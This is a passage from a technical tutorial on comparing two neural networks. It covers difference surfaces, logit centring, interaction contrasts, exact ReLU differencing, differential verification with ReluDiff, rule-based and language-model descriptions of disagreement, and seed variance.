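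Two networks can also predict different quantities under the same name. Training with squared error moves a network's predictions towards the mean of the possible outcomes, while training with absolute error moves them towards the median. If six days in ten are dry and 10 millimetres of rain fall on each of the others, the mean is 4 millimetres and the median is 0. Two perfect networks would therefore differ by 4 millimetres, and converting units would not remove the difference.

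### Raw scores, probabilities and labels

A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class. If z_1 to z_K are the scores for K classes, the probability of class k is

p_k = exp(z_k) / ( exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K) )

and the label is the class with the highest score. The experimenter can compare two classifiers at any of these three stages.

Raw scores need to be adjusted before they are subtracted. Adding the same constant c to all of a network's scores multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(c), so the probabilities stay the same. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 and scores of 7, 6 and 5 both give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but subtracting one set from the other gives a difference of 5 for every class. The constant can vary from input to input, so a surface made from raw score differences can have slopes and ridges that don't reflect any difference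 in the predicted probabilities.

The solution is to centre the scores by subtracting their mean over the classes, separately for each input. Both sets of scores then become 1, 0 and −1. Taking the difference between two classes' scores also removes the constant. *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023) compares training runs by the distribution of such a difference, the logit gap, over many inputs. Two networks can have the same distribution of gaps and still disagree on individual inputs, and a difference surface can show where they disagree.

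Unlike subtracting the mean over the classes, subtracting each class's mean score over the inputs can change the labels. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, did this deliberately to untrained networks with random weights, which otherwise give almost every image the same label. They averaged over a pool of test images. If the class means are 3, 0 and 0, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become −1, 1 and 0, and the label moves from the first class to the second.

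The choice between scores, probabilities and labels affects where two networks seem to differ most. The table shows two cases with two classes, A and B, where the gap is A's score minus B's:

| Gap in f | Gap in g | Probability of A in f | Probability of A in g | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 4.6 | 0.999 | 0.990 | same |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | different |

The networks' raw scores differ more in the top row (by 2.3, compared with 0.4 in the bottom row), but their probabilities differ more in the bottom row (by 0.10, compared with 0.009). The bottom row is also the only one where their labels differ. Raw scores are best for studying what the networks compute, and probabilities or labels for studying what a user would notice.

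When two networks output class labels, an agreement map colours each grid point by whether the labels match. Subtracting the labels would be meaningless, because class numbers are only names. An agreement map also works for models that return only a label. Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024), in *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, study where a language model switches between two class labels when given a few examples in its prompt. An agreement map could compare two such models.

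### Drawing the map

Blandfort and colleagues recommend choosing the type of difference to suit the question. The absolute value, or a yes-or-no value, is enough to find where two models disagree. The signed difference also shows which model's output is higher, so it is usually the better choice for a surface.

A signed map needs a colour scale with a neutral colour at zero and equal limits on both sides, such as −2 to 2. Plotting software often fits the scale to the data instead, which can make a difference of 0.001 look as large as a difference of 10. Maps of several input pairs should share one scale. If a single extreme value makes everything else look neutral, the experimenter can cap the scale and state that value in the caption.

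The number of grid points matters more than in a sweep, because going from 50 to 100 per input quadruples the number of runs for each network, from 2,500 to 10,000. Starting with a coarse grid and refining it where neighbouring values differ a lot often takes fewer runs, but, as in a sweep, it can miss features between grid points. For networks made of linear pieces, *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the weights to compute the exact pieces on a two-dimensional slice of the input space.

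The map should also show where the data lie. The textbook *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) does this for a classifier that separates two kinds of giant star. It plots the predicted probability over temperature and surface gravity, with six other inputs fixed at their medians, and draws the test stars as points. It warns that a star with other values of those six inputs belongs to a different slice, where the boundary between the classes lies a little higher or lower.

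The colour behind a star is therefore not the model's output for that star, because the star's six other measurements are not at the median. The boundary in that example only shifts, because the model is linear apart from its final step, but a neural network's boundary can also change shape. On a difference surface, the experimenter can colour each point by the value of D for the complete real example. If the points and the background often have different colours, the fixed inputs strongly influence the difference.

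An example in *Rashomon Alignment* shows why the data matter. A neural network and a support vector machine both reach 94% accuracy on an artificial dataset with two inputs, but they give the same label over only 45% of the input space. Each is wrong on 6% of the test examples, so they can disagree on at most 12% of them. Most of the disagreement must therefore be where there are few test examples.

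In the other, a logistic regression and a decision tree agree over 95% of the space, but their accuracies differ by 12 percentage points because the thin bands where they disagree contain at least 12% of the test examples. So the area of a patch on a map is a poor guide to its importance. *Rashomon Alignment* also compares pruned and unpruned decision trees on 92 real datasets. On several of them, the two trees agree on more than 80% of the test examples but on less than 30% of points spread evenly over the input space.

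### Splitting the surface into four parts

Some of a difference surface may be visible in single-input sweeps, so it is useful to separate what the second input adds. Let the baseline values of the two inputs be b1 and b2. The value of D at any grid point is the sum of four parts:

- the baseline value, D(b1, b2)
- the effect of changing x1 alone, D(x1, b2) − D(b1, b2)
- the effect of changing x2 alone, D(b1, x2) − D(b1, b2)
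- the interaction, I(x1, x2), which is whatever remains

Subtracting the other three parts from D(x1, x2) gives the formula for the interaction:

I(x1, x2) = D(x1, x2) − D(x1, b2) − D(b1, x2) + D(b1, b2)

The four-point contrast uses the values of D at the four corners of a rectangle, with the baseline at one corner and the point of interest at the opposite one. If D is a constant plus a function of x1 plus a function of x2, the terms cancel and the contrast is zero. The networks' baseline outputs and sweeps determine those three terms, so the contrast measures exactly the part of D that sweeps from that baseline miss.

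The same formula works for each network separately. From the baseline (0, 0) to the point (1, −1), the contrasts are

f: f(1, −1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, −1) + f(0, 0) = 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0

g: g(1, −1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, −1) + g(0, 0) = 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1

The contrast for D is the contrast for f minus the contrast for g, so it is 0 − (−1) = 1. The contrast equals the value of D at that point and everywhere else on the surface, because D is zero at the baseline and along both sweeps. A contrast of zero for D can mean either that neither network has an interaction or that both have the same one.

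The split depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, −1) instead, changing x1 to 1 raises D from 0 to 1, so the difference at (1, −1) is now entirely an effect of x1, with no interaction. At (1, 1), where the networks agree, the effect of x1 is still 1, but an interaction of −1 cancels it. With only two inputs, changing the baseline changes the split but not the surface. With more inputs, the surface can also change with the values at which the other inputs are held.

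Averages can replace the baseline. The constant is then the average of D over the whole grid. The effect of each x1 value is the average of its column minus that constant, and the effect of each x2 value is the average of its row minus the constant. If the two inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, D averages 1/6, and the effects of x1 = 1 and x2 = −1 are 1/12 each. The interaction at (1, −1) is then 1 − 1/6 − 1/12 − 1/12 = 2/3. This version doesn't depend on one arbitrary point, but it depends on the range of the grid and, like partial dependence, can include impossible combinations of inputs.

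### Reading the shapes

If D has the same nonzero value everywhere on the map, the networks respond identically to the two inputs apart from a constant offset. One network may add a constant, but a mistake in the unit conversion, an uncentred raw score or a different response to a third input would produce the same map. For example, if f includes a term 2·x3 that g lacks, fixing x3 at 1.5 gives an offset of 3 on every map of x1 and x2. Redrawing the map with another value of x3 would change the offset.

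A tilt, or flat, sloping surface, suggests that one network responds more strongly to one of the inputs. Scaling errors also cause tilts. If the networks are identical except that g's outputs are 10% too high, D is −0.1 times f and slopes wherever f does. An interaction with a fixed input can also cause a tilt, because x1·x3 looks like a slope of 2 in x1 when x3 stays at 2. Almost any surface looks flat over a small enough range, so the map should cover a realistic range before anyone concludes that the difference is linear.

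Ridges often appear because the two networks have thresholds in different places. Suppose each network outputs 1 when x1 is above its threshold and 0 otherwise. If the threshold is 0 in f and 0.2 in g, D is 1 in the strip between 0 and 0.2 and zero elsewhere. This ridge runs parallel to the x2 axis, and a sweep of x1 would also show it. The running example has diagonal ridges, along the line x1 = −x2, because the point where the ReLU in g switches on depends on both inputs.

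With classifiers, a ridge can come from the formula that converts scores to probabilities. If f's score gap between two classes is 0.4 higher than g's at every input, the difference in probability is about 0.10 near the boundary between the classes, but only 0.003 where g's probability is already 0.99. The probability map then shows a ridge along the boundary, even though the score gaps differ by the same amount everywhere. Comparing the probability map with the map of centred scores shows whether this has happened.

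A patch is an isolated area of difference. It may mean that one network has learned a special case, such as a different response to rain on frozen ground. It may also lie outside the region covered by the training data, where training does little to make networks agree. Or it may appear because one program cuts off negative outputs and the other doesn't. A patch only one grid point wide can't be interpreted without a finer grid. Any of these shapes can also come from the random seed, so a map of two networks that differ only in their seed is a useful comparison.

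Looking at a surface is not a reliable way to tell whether it contains an interaction. The function sin(x1) + sin(x2) has isolated peaks and hollows, like an egg carton, yet its four-point contrast is zero everywhere. The function x1·x2 is all interaction when measured from the baseline (0, 0), but it looks almost like a tilted plane on a map that covers only a small area around (5, 5).

### Comparing interactions across architectures

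Four-point contrasts can also summarise interactions over a whole dataset. Li, Jaekel and Dellen (2026) used them to compare five architectures in *Learning nonlinear interactions and cross-feature couplings with product-unit residual networks*. While an ordinary unit weights its inputs and adds them, a product unit raises each input to a learned power and multiplies the results. Powers of 1 and 1 give x1·x2, and powers of 1 and −1 give x1/x2.

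Two of the five architectures contain product units, one using real numbers and the other complex numbers. The remaining three use ordinary units and consist of a plain network, a network with shortcut connections between layers, and a network that uses complex numbers.

To measure the interaction between two inputs, the researchers paired a test example with a randomly drawn training example. They ran the network on four versions of the test example: unchanged, with one of the two inputs replaced by the training example's value, with the other replaced, and with both replaced. The four outputs give one contrast. The interaction strength is the average absolute contrast over 256 such pairs of examples, or fewer if the test set was smaller. All five architectures predicted the target on the same standardised scale, so their interaction strengths are comparable.

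The main test used a standard artificial problem, Friedman 1, with ten inputs between 0 and 1:

y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5

Only x1 and x2 interact, and the last five inputs have no effect. Li and colleagues trained each architecture with five seeds and drew five samples of example pairs, which gives 25 rankings of the 45 possible input pairs. Every architecture ranked the true pair first in all 25. The table shows how much of the total interaction strength belonged to that pair, along with the root mean square error on test data:

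| Architecture | Share of the true pair | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.0% | 0.170 |
| Shortcuts | 31.4% | 0.174 |
| Complex numbers | 27.4% | 0.186 |
| Product units, real | 31.5% | 0.159 |
| Product units, complex | 60.7% | 0.078 |

The strength of the true pair was almost the same in all five, between 0.363 and 0.370. The difference comes from false interactions in the 44 pairs that don't interact. Their strengths add up to about 0.8 in the plain network and 0.24 in the complex product-unit network.

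Much of this may reflect its lower error. Small output errors produce small contrasts for every pair, and taking absolute values prevents them from cancelling. A network with half the error should therefore have weaker false interactions whatever its architecture. Product units alone don't explain the result, because the real-valued version scored about the same as the plain network. Comparing networks with equal errors would be more informative about architecture.

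The difference was clearer on a harder problem. The target was x1·x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6·x7 plus a little noise, with 20 irrelevant inputs. Nine pairs of inputs share a product. The complex product-unit network put these nine pairs in the top nine places in all 15 rankings, which came from three seeds with five samples each. The other four architectures found only three of the nine.

The four unsuccessful architectures probably failed because they had learned little of the product of four inputs. Their test errors were between 0.13 and 0.14, while a network that learned the product of three inputs perfectly and ignored the product of four would have an error of about 0.11. The complex product-unit network had an error of 0.08. On an easier target, x1·x2 + x3·x4, all four architectures tested found both pairs every time.

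In real data, the true interactions are unknown. On measurements of concrete strength, the ten strongest pairs had nearly equal strengths, and the list often changed when the researchers retrained the same architecture. The score also discards the sign, so x1·x2 and −x1·x2 get the same strengths. As with ICE curves, the remedy is to subtract one network from the other first, then average the absolute contrasts of the difference D.

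### Planes through three images

Pairs of pixels are poor axes for comparing image classifiers, because changing two pixels out of many thousands rarely affects the output. In 2022, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, used a plane through three real images instead. If the images are A, B and C, each point on the plane is

A + s·(B − A) + t·(C − A)

for some numbers s and t. Setting both to 0 gives A, setting s to 1 and t to 0 gives B, and setting both to 1/3 gives the average of the three. Every pixel changes at once, and the two axes of the map are blends of images instead of single inputs.

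The researchers chose real images because the labels hardly varied on planes through images of random pixels, which are far from real ones. One network classified all of these as birds, while another classified them as frogs or cars. The researchers also proved that if a network's output changes slowly enough with its input, the output is nearly constant over most random images. The maps had much more structure between real images.

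Blends are still not real photographs. The triangle between the three images covers only about a third of the plotted rectangle, and at least one image has a negative weight everywhere outside the triangle.

To compare two networks, Somepalli and colleagues drew 500 sets of three images from CIFAR-10's training data and tested both networks at 2,500 points on the plane through each set. Two copies of ResNet-18 trained from different seeds gave the same label at 83.7% of the points. Their test accuracy was 95.3%, so they must have agreed on at least 90.6% of the test images. They therefore disagreed more often on the planes than on the test images. Two copies of a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, gave the same label at 75.1% of the points.

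Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, had similar maps even when their designs differed. The maps of the vision transformer and two other kinds of network clearly differed from those of the convolutional networks and from each other. Somepalli and colleagues write that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer make similar predictions on test data but have very different decision boundaries. But ResNet-18's accuracy was 95.3% and the vision transformer's was 75.5%, so the two must have labeled at least 19.8% of the test images differently. Some of the difference between their maps probably reflects how well each network had learned the task.

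Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted the linear pieces on a plane through three handwritten digits for seven training methods. An ordinary classifier had 12,817 pieces and 88% accuracy, while SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images, had 4,297 and 84%. The training methods divide the plane differently, but the counts can't be used to locate where the networks' outputs differ, because two networks can have the same number of pieces in different places.

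Swaminathan and Akgün tested whether four images that a network labels alike can be joined by a surface of images that all get the same label. They tried 1,000 sets of four images for each of six classifiers. Simply blending the four images gave a surface with the same label at every point checked in only 6.5% to 41.5% of cases, depending on the classifier. But after they divided the surface into smaller pieces and moved the points with the wrong label, they found a surface that passed this check in all 6,000 cases.

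If one network's map of a flat plane shows a class as a single area and another's shows it as two separate areas, those two areas may still connect outside the plane. The maps prove that the networks differ on that plane, but not that the second network splits the class in two.

### The cost of checking every pair

With d inputs there are d·(d − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 inputs have 190. A grid of 50 by 50 points for each pair takes 190 × 2,500 = 475,000 runs per network, or 950,000 for both. Small networks can do this quickly. At the speeds Li and colleagues measured on one graphics card, their plain network would need about 1.5 seconds for 475,000 runs and the complex product-unit network about 3.3 seconds. A weather model that takes a second per run would need five and a half days for the same number of runs.

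Looking at 190 maps takes longer than computing them, so it helps to rank the input pairs first. Computing all 190 contrasts between one example and one baseline takes only 211 runs per network: one for the example, 20 with a single input replaced and 190 with two replaced. Repeating this for 256 pairs of examples takes about 54,000 runs per network. The experimenter can then draw surfaces only for the input pairs where D has the largest average contrasts.

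Even a complete set of surfaces from one baseline can miss a difference that involves three inputs. Suppose f computes x1·x2·x3 and g always outputs 0. With a baseline of zeros, all three surfaces are flat because the input held fixed is 0. With x3 fixed at 1, the surface over x1 and x2 is x1·x2. Li and colleagues' pairwise score could detect products of more than two inputs because the other inputs kept their values from real examples. Since 20 inputs have 1,140 triples, repeating the pairwise contrasts from several real examples is usually more practical than mapping every triple.

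## Describing all the regions where two networks disagree

For networks with 20 inputs, even all 190 difference surfaces cover only thin slices of the input space. Other methods describe the disagreement over the whole space or a large part of it. Some calculate it from the weights, some fit simple rules to examples on which the networks disagree, and one uses a language model to describe the difference in words.

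### The running example in six sectors

The difference between two ReLU networks is linear wherever no unit in either network switches on or off. In f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the units switch at the lines x1 = 0 and x2 = 0. In g(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2), the only unit switches at x1 + x2 = 0. The three lines cut the plane into six sectors, and in each sector a single formula gives the difference D = f − g:

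| Sector | f | g | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | 0 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0, x1 + x2 > 0 | x1 | x1 + x2 | −x2 |
| x1 > 0, x2 < 0, x1 + x2 < 0 | x1 | 0 | x1 |
| x1 < 0, x2 < 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 < 0 | x2 | 0 | x2 |
| x1 < 0, x2 > 0, x1 + x2 > 0 | x2 | x1 + x2 | −x1 |

D is zero in two sectors and positive in the other four, so f is never lower than g. The gap has no upper limit. At (100, −100), which is outside a map that runs from −1 to 1, f gives 100 and g gives 0.

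### Subtracting two networks exactly

Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations*, automate this calculation. They convert each ReLU network into a typed affine decision structure, which works like a decision tree. Each node tests a linear inequality, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, and each leaf holds a linear formula for the output. The conversion follows the network from input to output:

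1. Start with the inputs as symbols instead of numbers.
2. At each weighted sum, update the formulas.
3. At each ReLU, split into two branches. In one, the number entering the ReLU is at least zero and the formula stays the same. In the other, it is negative and zero replaces the formula.
4. Write down the formula that each branch has reached at the output.

The structure for f tests x1 ≥ 0 and then x2 ≥ 0, which gives four leaves, and the structure for g has one test and two leaves. To subtract g from f, the method replaces every leaf of f's structure with a copy of g's and subtracts the formulas. Two of the resulting eight leaves are impossible, because two positive numbers cannot have a negative sum and two negative numbers cannot have a positive one. The other six leaves are the six sectors. If they all held the formula 0, the two networks would compute the same function.

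The same procedure works for class labels. Suppose f and g each control an alarm that sounds when the output is at least 0.5. Adding this test to both structures and comparing the results shows that the alarms differ in two regions, and in both, f's alarm sounds and g's does not. In one region, x1 is at least 0.5 and x1 + x2 is below 0.5. In the other, x2 is at least 0.5 and x1 + x2 is below 0.5.

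Schlüter and colleagues tried this on two small networks with the same architecture but different training settings. Both had learned a continuous version of the "exclusive or" function, which is 1 at the corners (0, 1) and (1, 0) of a square and 0 at the other two. The networks' outputs differed most in the middle of the square, far from the corners where the task fixes the answer. A structure that keeps only differences above 0.3 contained eight regions, all near the centre. But when the researchers turned the outputs into labels with a cut-off of 0.5, the networks agreed in the centre and disagreed mainly along the diagonal boundaries between the classes.

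The difference structure for these two networks was about twice the size of the originals. In the worst case, its size is the product of the two original sizes, and each original can already be exponentially larger than its network. Two networks with 20 ReLUs each have 40 units in total that can be on or off, which allows about a trillion combinations. Most of these are impossible if there are few inputs. With two inputs and one hidden layer per network, 40 lines cut the plane into at most 821 pieces. With 20 inputs, the limit is about 620 billion pieces. Schlüter and colleagues write that even recognising handwritten digits requires special measures to keep the structures manageable.

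### Proving a limit on the difference

A complete list of regions is often unnecessary. An engineer who has compressed a network to fit on a small device mainly wants to know that its outputs never differ from the original's by more than some tolerance ε. Differential verification tries to prove this for every input in a box, where each coordinate of the input stays within a given range.

Calculating the range of each network's output and subtracting can overestimate how much the networks differ, because it ignores the fact that both receive the same input. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, for x between −1 and 1. The first ranges from −2.1 to 2.1 and the second from −2 to 2, so subtracting the ranges allows any difference between −4.1 and 4.1. The true difference is 0.1x, which is between −0.1 and 0.1.

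ReluDiff avoids much of this error by pairing each unit in one network with the corresponding unit in the other. It bounds the difference between the two units' values and carries these bounds forward layer by layer. If the bound on the output difference is below ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the program tests some inputs in the box for an output difference of ε or more. If it finds none, it cuts the box in two along the input that seems to contribute most to the uncertainty and repeats the process on each half. It stops with a proof, a counterexample or no answer.

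Cutting the box helps because fewer units can switch within a smaller box. In the running example, both f and g range from 0 to 2 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so subtracting the ranges puts D between −2 and 2. After cuts at x1 = 0 and x2 = 0, the formulas for f and g are identical in the two quarters where x1 and x2 have the same sign. In the other two quarters, both outputs range from 0 to 1, so D lies between −1 and 1. The upper limit is now exact, but the true lower limit is 0.

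Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff by comparing 49 networks with compressed copies that had 16-bit weights instead of 32-bit ones. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 statements about the pairs, within 30 minutes each. Two tools designed for single networks each proved at most 413. One of these tools could not prove in several hours that a network is identical to itself, which ReluDiff proved in less than a second.

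The method also reached its limits suddenly. For networks that recognise handwritten digits, each box contained all versions of one image in which every pixel changes by at most 3 of 255 brightness levels. ReluDiff proved all 100 statements about a network with 1,024 hidden units in a total of 78 seconds. For a network with 4,096 hidden units, it proved only 22 of 100 and took 39 hours, nearly all on the 78 it failed to prove. It proved all 100 for the larger network when only three pixels could change, but over their whole range.

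These pairs were also unusually easy to compare, since rounding the weights barely changes a network. ReluDiff needs two networks with the same layout, and its advantage comes from paired units that behave alike. Even when two networks trained from different seeds share a layout, the fifth unit in one generally doesn't correspond to the fifth unit in the other, so pairing them would bring little benefit. Schlüter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that verification tools scaled better than their own structures, but were still far from handling practical networks and did not fully describe where and how two networks differ.

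### Fitting rules to the disagreements

Without the weights, an experimenter can treat disagreement as something to predict. Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, do this with DeltaXplainer, a method for comparing two classifiers with two classes each:

1. Combine the training inputs of both models.
2. Run both models on every input, and mark it 1 if their labels differ and 0 if they match.
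3. Train a decision tree to predict these marks. A setting controls the smallest number of examples allowed in a leaf.
4. Turn each leaf that predicts disagreement into a rule.

A rule gives a range for each input that matters. In an artificial loan dataset, for example, one rule covers applicants with a salary above about 170,825, an education level between 7.17 and 9.17 and an age of at most 109.62. The age limit is strange presumably because the experiment had shifted the ages, salaries and education levels in part of the data.

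Two measures show how good such rules are. Precision is the share of predicted disagreements that are real, and recall is the share of real disagreements that the rules predict. Rida and colleagues measured both on three datasets with 10,000 examples each. They trained one random forest on the first part of the data and another on all of it, after changing the second part in one of three ways. The table gives the average results on electricity market data, with at least 1% of the examples in every leaf:

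| Change to the second part | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| Shuffled values | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 30.3 |
| Constant shift | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 7.5 |

The rules work well for the constant shift, which makes the models disagree in a few large regions. For random noise, the 95% accuracy is misleading. Judging from the other figures in that row, the models disagree on only about 5% of the examples, so a method that never predicted disagreement would be about as accurate. Allowing leaves with a single example raises recall to 0.39, but also raises the average number of rules to 61.5, more than most people would read.

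### Growing two trees together

DeltaXplainer's rules show where two models disagree but not what each model does there. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) grow a decision tree for each model together, as a joint surrogate tree. Trees fitted separately are hard to compare because they rarely make the same splits.

At each node, their algorithm looks for one split that sorts the labels of both models as cleanly as possible. The two trees share such splits until a single split can separate one model's labels perfectly, or until one model gives every remaining example the same label. After that, each model has its own branches. The models disagree wherever a leaf for one overlaps a leaf for the other that has a different label. In the paper's breast cancer example, a logistic regression and a random forest share a first split at 116.05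 on one measurement. When that measurement is between 116.05 and 118.85 and another is below 0.1, the tree assigns label 1 to the logistic regression and label 0 to the random forest.

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets, using the two pairs of models with the largest and smallest differences in accuracy among those they had trained for each dataset. With at most six splits from top to bottom, the joint tree needed about 21 rules on average, compared with 337 for separate trees. Precision was nearly the same, but recall was about 23% lower. An extra split of the leaves in the predicted regions raised precision by 11% and lowered recall by another 15%.

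They also compared the joint tree with a single tree trained directly on the disagreements, much as in DeltaXplainer. The joint tree's score, which combined precision and recall, was 90% higher on average. Most of that gain comes from three pairs on which the single tree scored below 0.1, and the single tree scored slightly higher on 6 of the 18 pairs. The joint tree's advantage was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The stronger argument for the joint tree is that it shows what each model does on either side of a split.

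The results varied a lot between pairs. A neural network and a gradient boosting model disagreed on 20% of the examples in census data, and the joint tree predicted these disagreements with a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.88, using 18 rules. A neural network and a random forest with similar accuracy on artificial waveforms disagreed on 11% of the examples. For this pair, the tree's precision was 0.10 and its recall was 0.02, so its predictions were no better than chance.

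In six of the eight datasets with detailed results, recall was lower for the pair of models with the closer accuracies, which is discouraging for anyone comparing networks with equal scores. In the same six datasets, this pair also disagreed less often, which leaves fewer examples of disagreement to learn from. None of the 16 pairs in these results consists of two neural networks.

In a case study of advertising, a company's model overestimated how many non-homeowners would respond to an advertisement, and the researchers applied a correction meant to reduce this bias. The joint tree showed that the corrected model predicted responses from non-homeowners aged under 25 or over 34, but the original model did not.

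### Regions that rules miss

Both methods describe disagreement with boxes whose sides are parallel to the axes, so they can only approximate a region with a slanted boundary. In the alarm example, one of the two regions is x1 ≥ 0.5 and x1 + x2 < 0.5. On the square from −1 to 1, the largest box inside this region is x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ −0.5, which covers two thirds of it. The smallest box containing the whole region is x1 ≥ 0.5 and x2 ≤ 0, but the alarms agree in a quarter of that box. More boxes can cover more of the region by forming a staircase along the slanted edge. Two boxes inside the region cover 83% of it, four cover 92% and eight cover 96%, so halving the missed area takes twice as many boxes. If the edge slanted across three inputs, it would take roughly four times as many.

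Thin regions are harder for a decision tree to describe. Suppose one classifier switches its label at x1 + x2 = 0 and another at x1 + x2 = 0.1. They disagree in a diagonal strip that covers 4.9% of the square, and the largest box that fits inside the strip covers only 1.3% of the strip. If the examples are spread evenly and each leaf must contain at least 1% of them, at most 44% of any leaf can lie in the strip. The tree will therefore predict agreement everywhere, apart from chance variations in the sample. Two networks that have learned almost the same boundary are likely to disagree in a thin strip like this one.

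A region of disagreement can also be missing from the rules because it is small, even if it is a perfect box. In one of the loan experiments, a single rule with two conditions predicted every disagreement correctly and covered 6.4% of the examples. When Rida and colleagues required each leaf to hold at least 10% of the examples, the tree produced a rule in only one of ten runs. With random noise instead of a shift, even a 1% minimum eliminated all the rules on the loan data. An empty rule set is therefore not evidence that two models agree. Reporting the share of examples on which they disagree, along with the rules, solves this problem.

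### Asking a language model to describe the difference

In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) give a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of two classifiers. In the prompt, they explain what the inputs mean and ask for the numerical ranges in which the classifiers differ. The language model answers with a short text.

To test the description, a second language model receives it along with new inputs and the first classifier's labels, and has to predict the second classifier's labels. It then predicts the first classifier's labels from the second's. If the description is good, the predictions should be right both where the classifiers agree and where they differ.

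The classifiers were logistic regressions, decision trees and neural networks with one hidden layer. Doda and colleagues made different versions of each by adding random noise to its numbers, and selected pairs whose accuracies were within five percentage points of each other. They tried four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3. The table gives the range of their average scores for neural networks that disagreed on 20% to 25% of the examples:

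| Dataset | All examples | Where the networks agree | Where they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 0.80–0.82 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.62–0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.73–0.82 | 0.80–0.90 | 0.53–0.58 |
| Cars | 0.60–0.68 | 0.64–0.74 | 0.47–0.58 |

Doda and colleagues point out that the scores are well above random guessing, but this is a weak standard. The second language model already has one network's labels, so it could copy them and be right on 75% to 80% of all examples without reading the description. The scores for blood donors are barely higher than that, and those for cars are lower.

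However, copying would score zero where the networks disagree, so the descriptions may still contain useful information. With Gemini's descriptions of the blood donor networks, the second model changed the label on 66% of the examples where the networks disagree and 14% of those where they agree. That is a recall of 0.66 and, if the networks disagree on 22.5% of the examples, a precision of about 0.58. The second model may owe some of this success to its own guesses about who gives blood. Repeating the test without the description would show how much.

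The test is also small, with only about 78 blood donors available, so any one pair of networks disagreed on fewer than 20 of them. The descriptions have problems too. One mentions people whose last donation was less than −70 months ago, apparently because the language model mistook rescaled values for numbers of months.

Adding the classifiers' internal structure to the prompt helped a lot with decision trees, raising overall accuracy to around 0.9 for some language models. Adding neural network weights made little difference, and GPT-4o's overall score for cars fell from 0.68 to 0.63. This makes sense because a decision tree is much closer to a verbal description than a table of weights is. Newer language models may make better use of the weights.

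### Guarantees, cost and the choice of data

The methods differ in what they require and in what their results prove:

| Method | Requires | Guarantee | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed affine decision structures | Both sets of weights | Exact difference at every input | Size grows very fast with units and inputs |
| ReluDiff | Both sets of weights, same layout | Proven limit within a box, if it finishes | Large boxes in large networks |
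| DeltaXplainer and joint trees | Outputs on a sample | None beyond the sample | Thin, small or slanted regions |
| VERBA | Outputs on a sample that fits in a prompt | None | Vague or wrong descriptions |

Fitting a tree to 10,000 examples takes only 10,000 runs of each network and a little extra computing, so it is a sensible first step. The rules also have an advantage over a verbal description, because people can test them on fresh examples without judging what a sentence means. But each input variable needs to mean something on its own. A rule about the brightness of pixel 3,017 explains nothing, and Haldar and colleagues consider images and text an open problem. Their method also applies only to labels, though they suggest handling numerical outputs by marking differences above a threshold.

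Whether a fitted method finds any disagreement can depend on the data. On the readings from the two thermometers on one roof, f and g never disagree, so both rule methods return an empty list, although the exact calculation finds disagreement in four of the six sectors. To account for a broken thermometer, an experimenter can fit the rules to artificial readings spread over the whole square, where the two alarms disagree on about 19% of the inputs.

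Sampling can also give a statistical limit, though a weaker one than a proof. If two networks agree on all of 10,000 independently drawn inputs, one can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than 0.03% of inputs from that source. This limit does not apply to inputs from other sources, and it does not restrict how large a rare difference can be. ReluDiff's limit holds for every input in its box, but an input that is rare or never occurs in practice can prevent the proof.

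## Separating a real difference from the effect of random seeds

Sweeps, impulse responses and output-difference maps compare two particular networks, but the experimenter often wants to know whether two training recipes differ. Comparing one network from each recipe isn't enough to tell, because retraining either network with a new seed would also change the function it computes.

Giving both recipes the same seed doesn't separate a real difference from the effect of the seed. If the architectures differ, the same random numbers become different starting weights. Even with the same architecture, *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş et al., 2025) found that extremely small disturbances early in training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, although this sensitivity fades quickly as training continues. A slight change to a recipe can therefore produce a different network, just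 as a new seed can, even if the change has no consistent effect.

To separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the random seed, researchers can train several networks with each recipe, changing only the seed, and compare the differences between recipes with the differences among networks trained with the same recipe.

### Variance within and between recipes

Take one grid point of a sweep. Let a be the output there of a network from recipe A, and b the output of a network from recipe B. Each output is the recipe's average over all seeds plus a deviation due to the particular seed:

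a = μ_A + u

b = μ_B + v

The deviations u and v average zero, and their variances are σ_A² and σ_B². Subtracting and squaring gives

(a − b)² = (μ_A − μ_B)² + 2(μ_A − μ_B)(u − v) + u² + v² − 2uv

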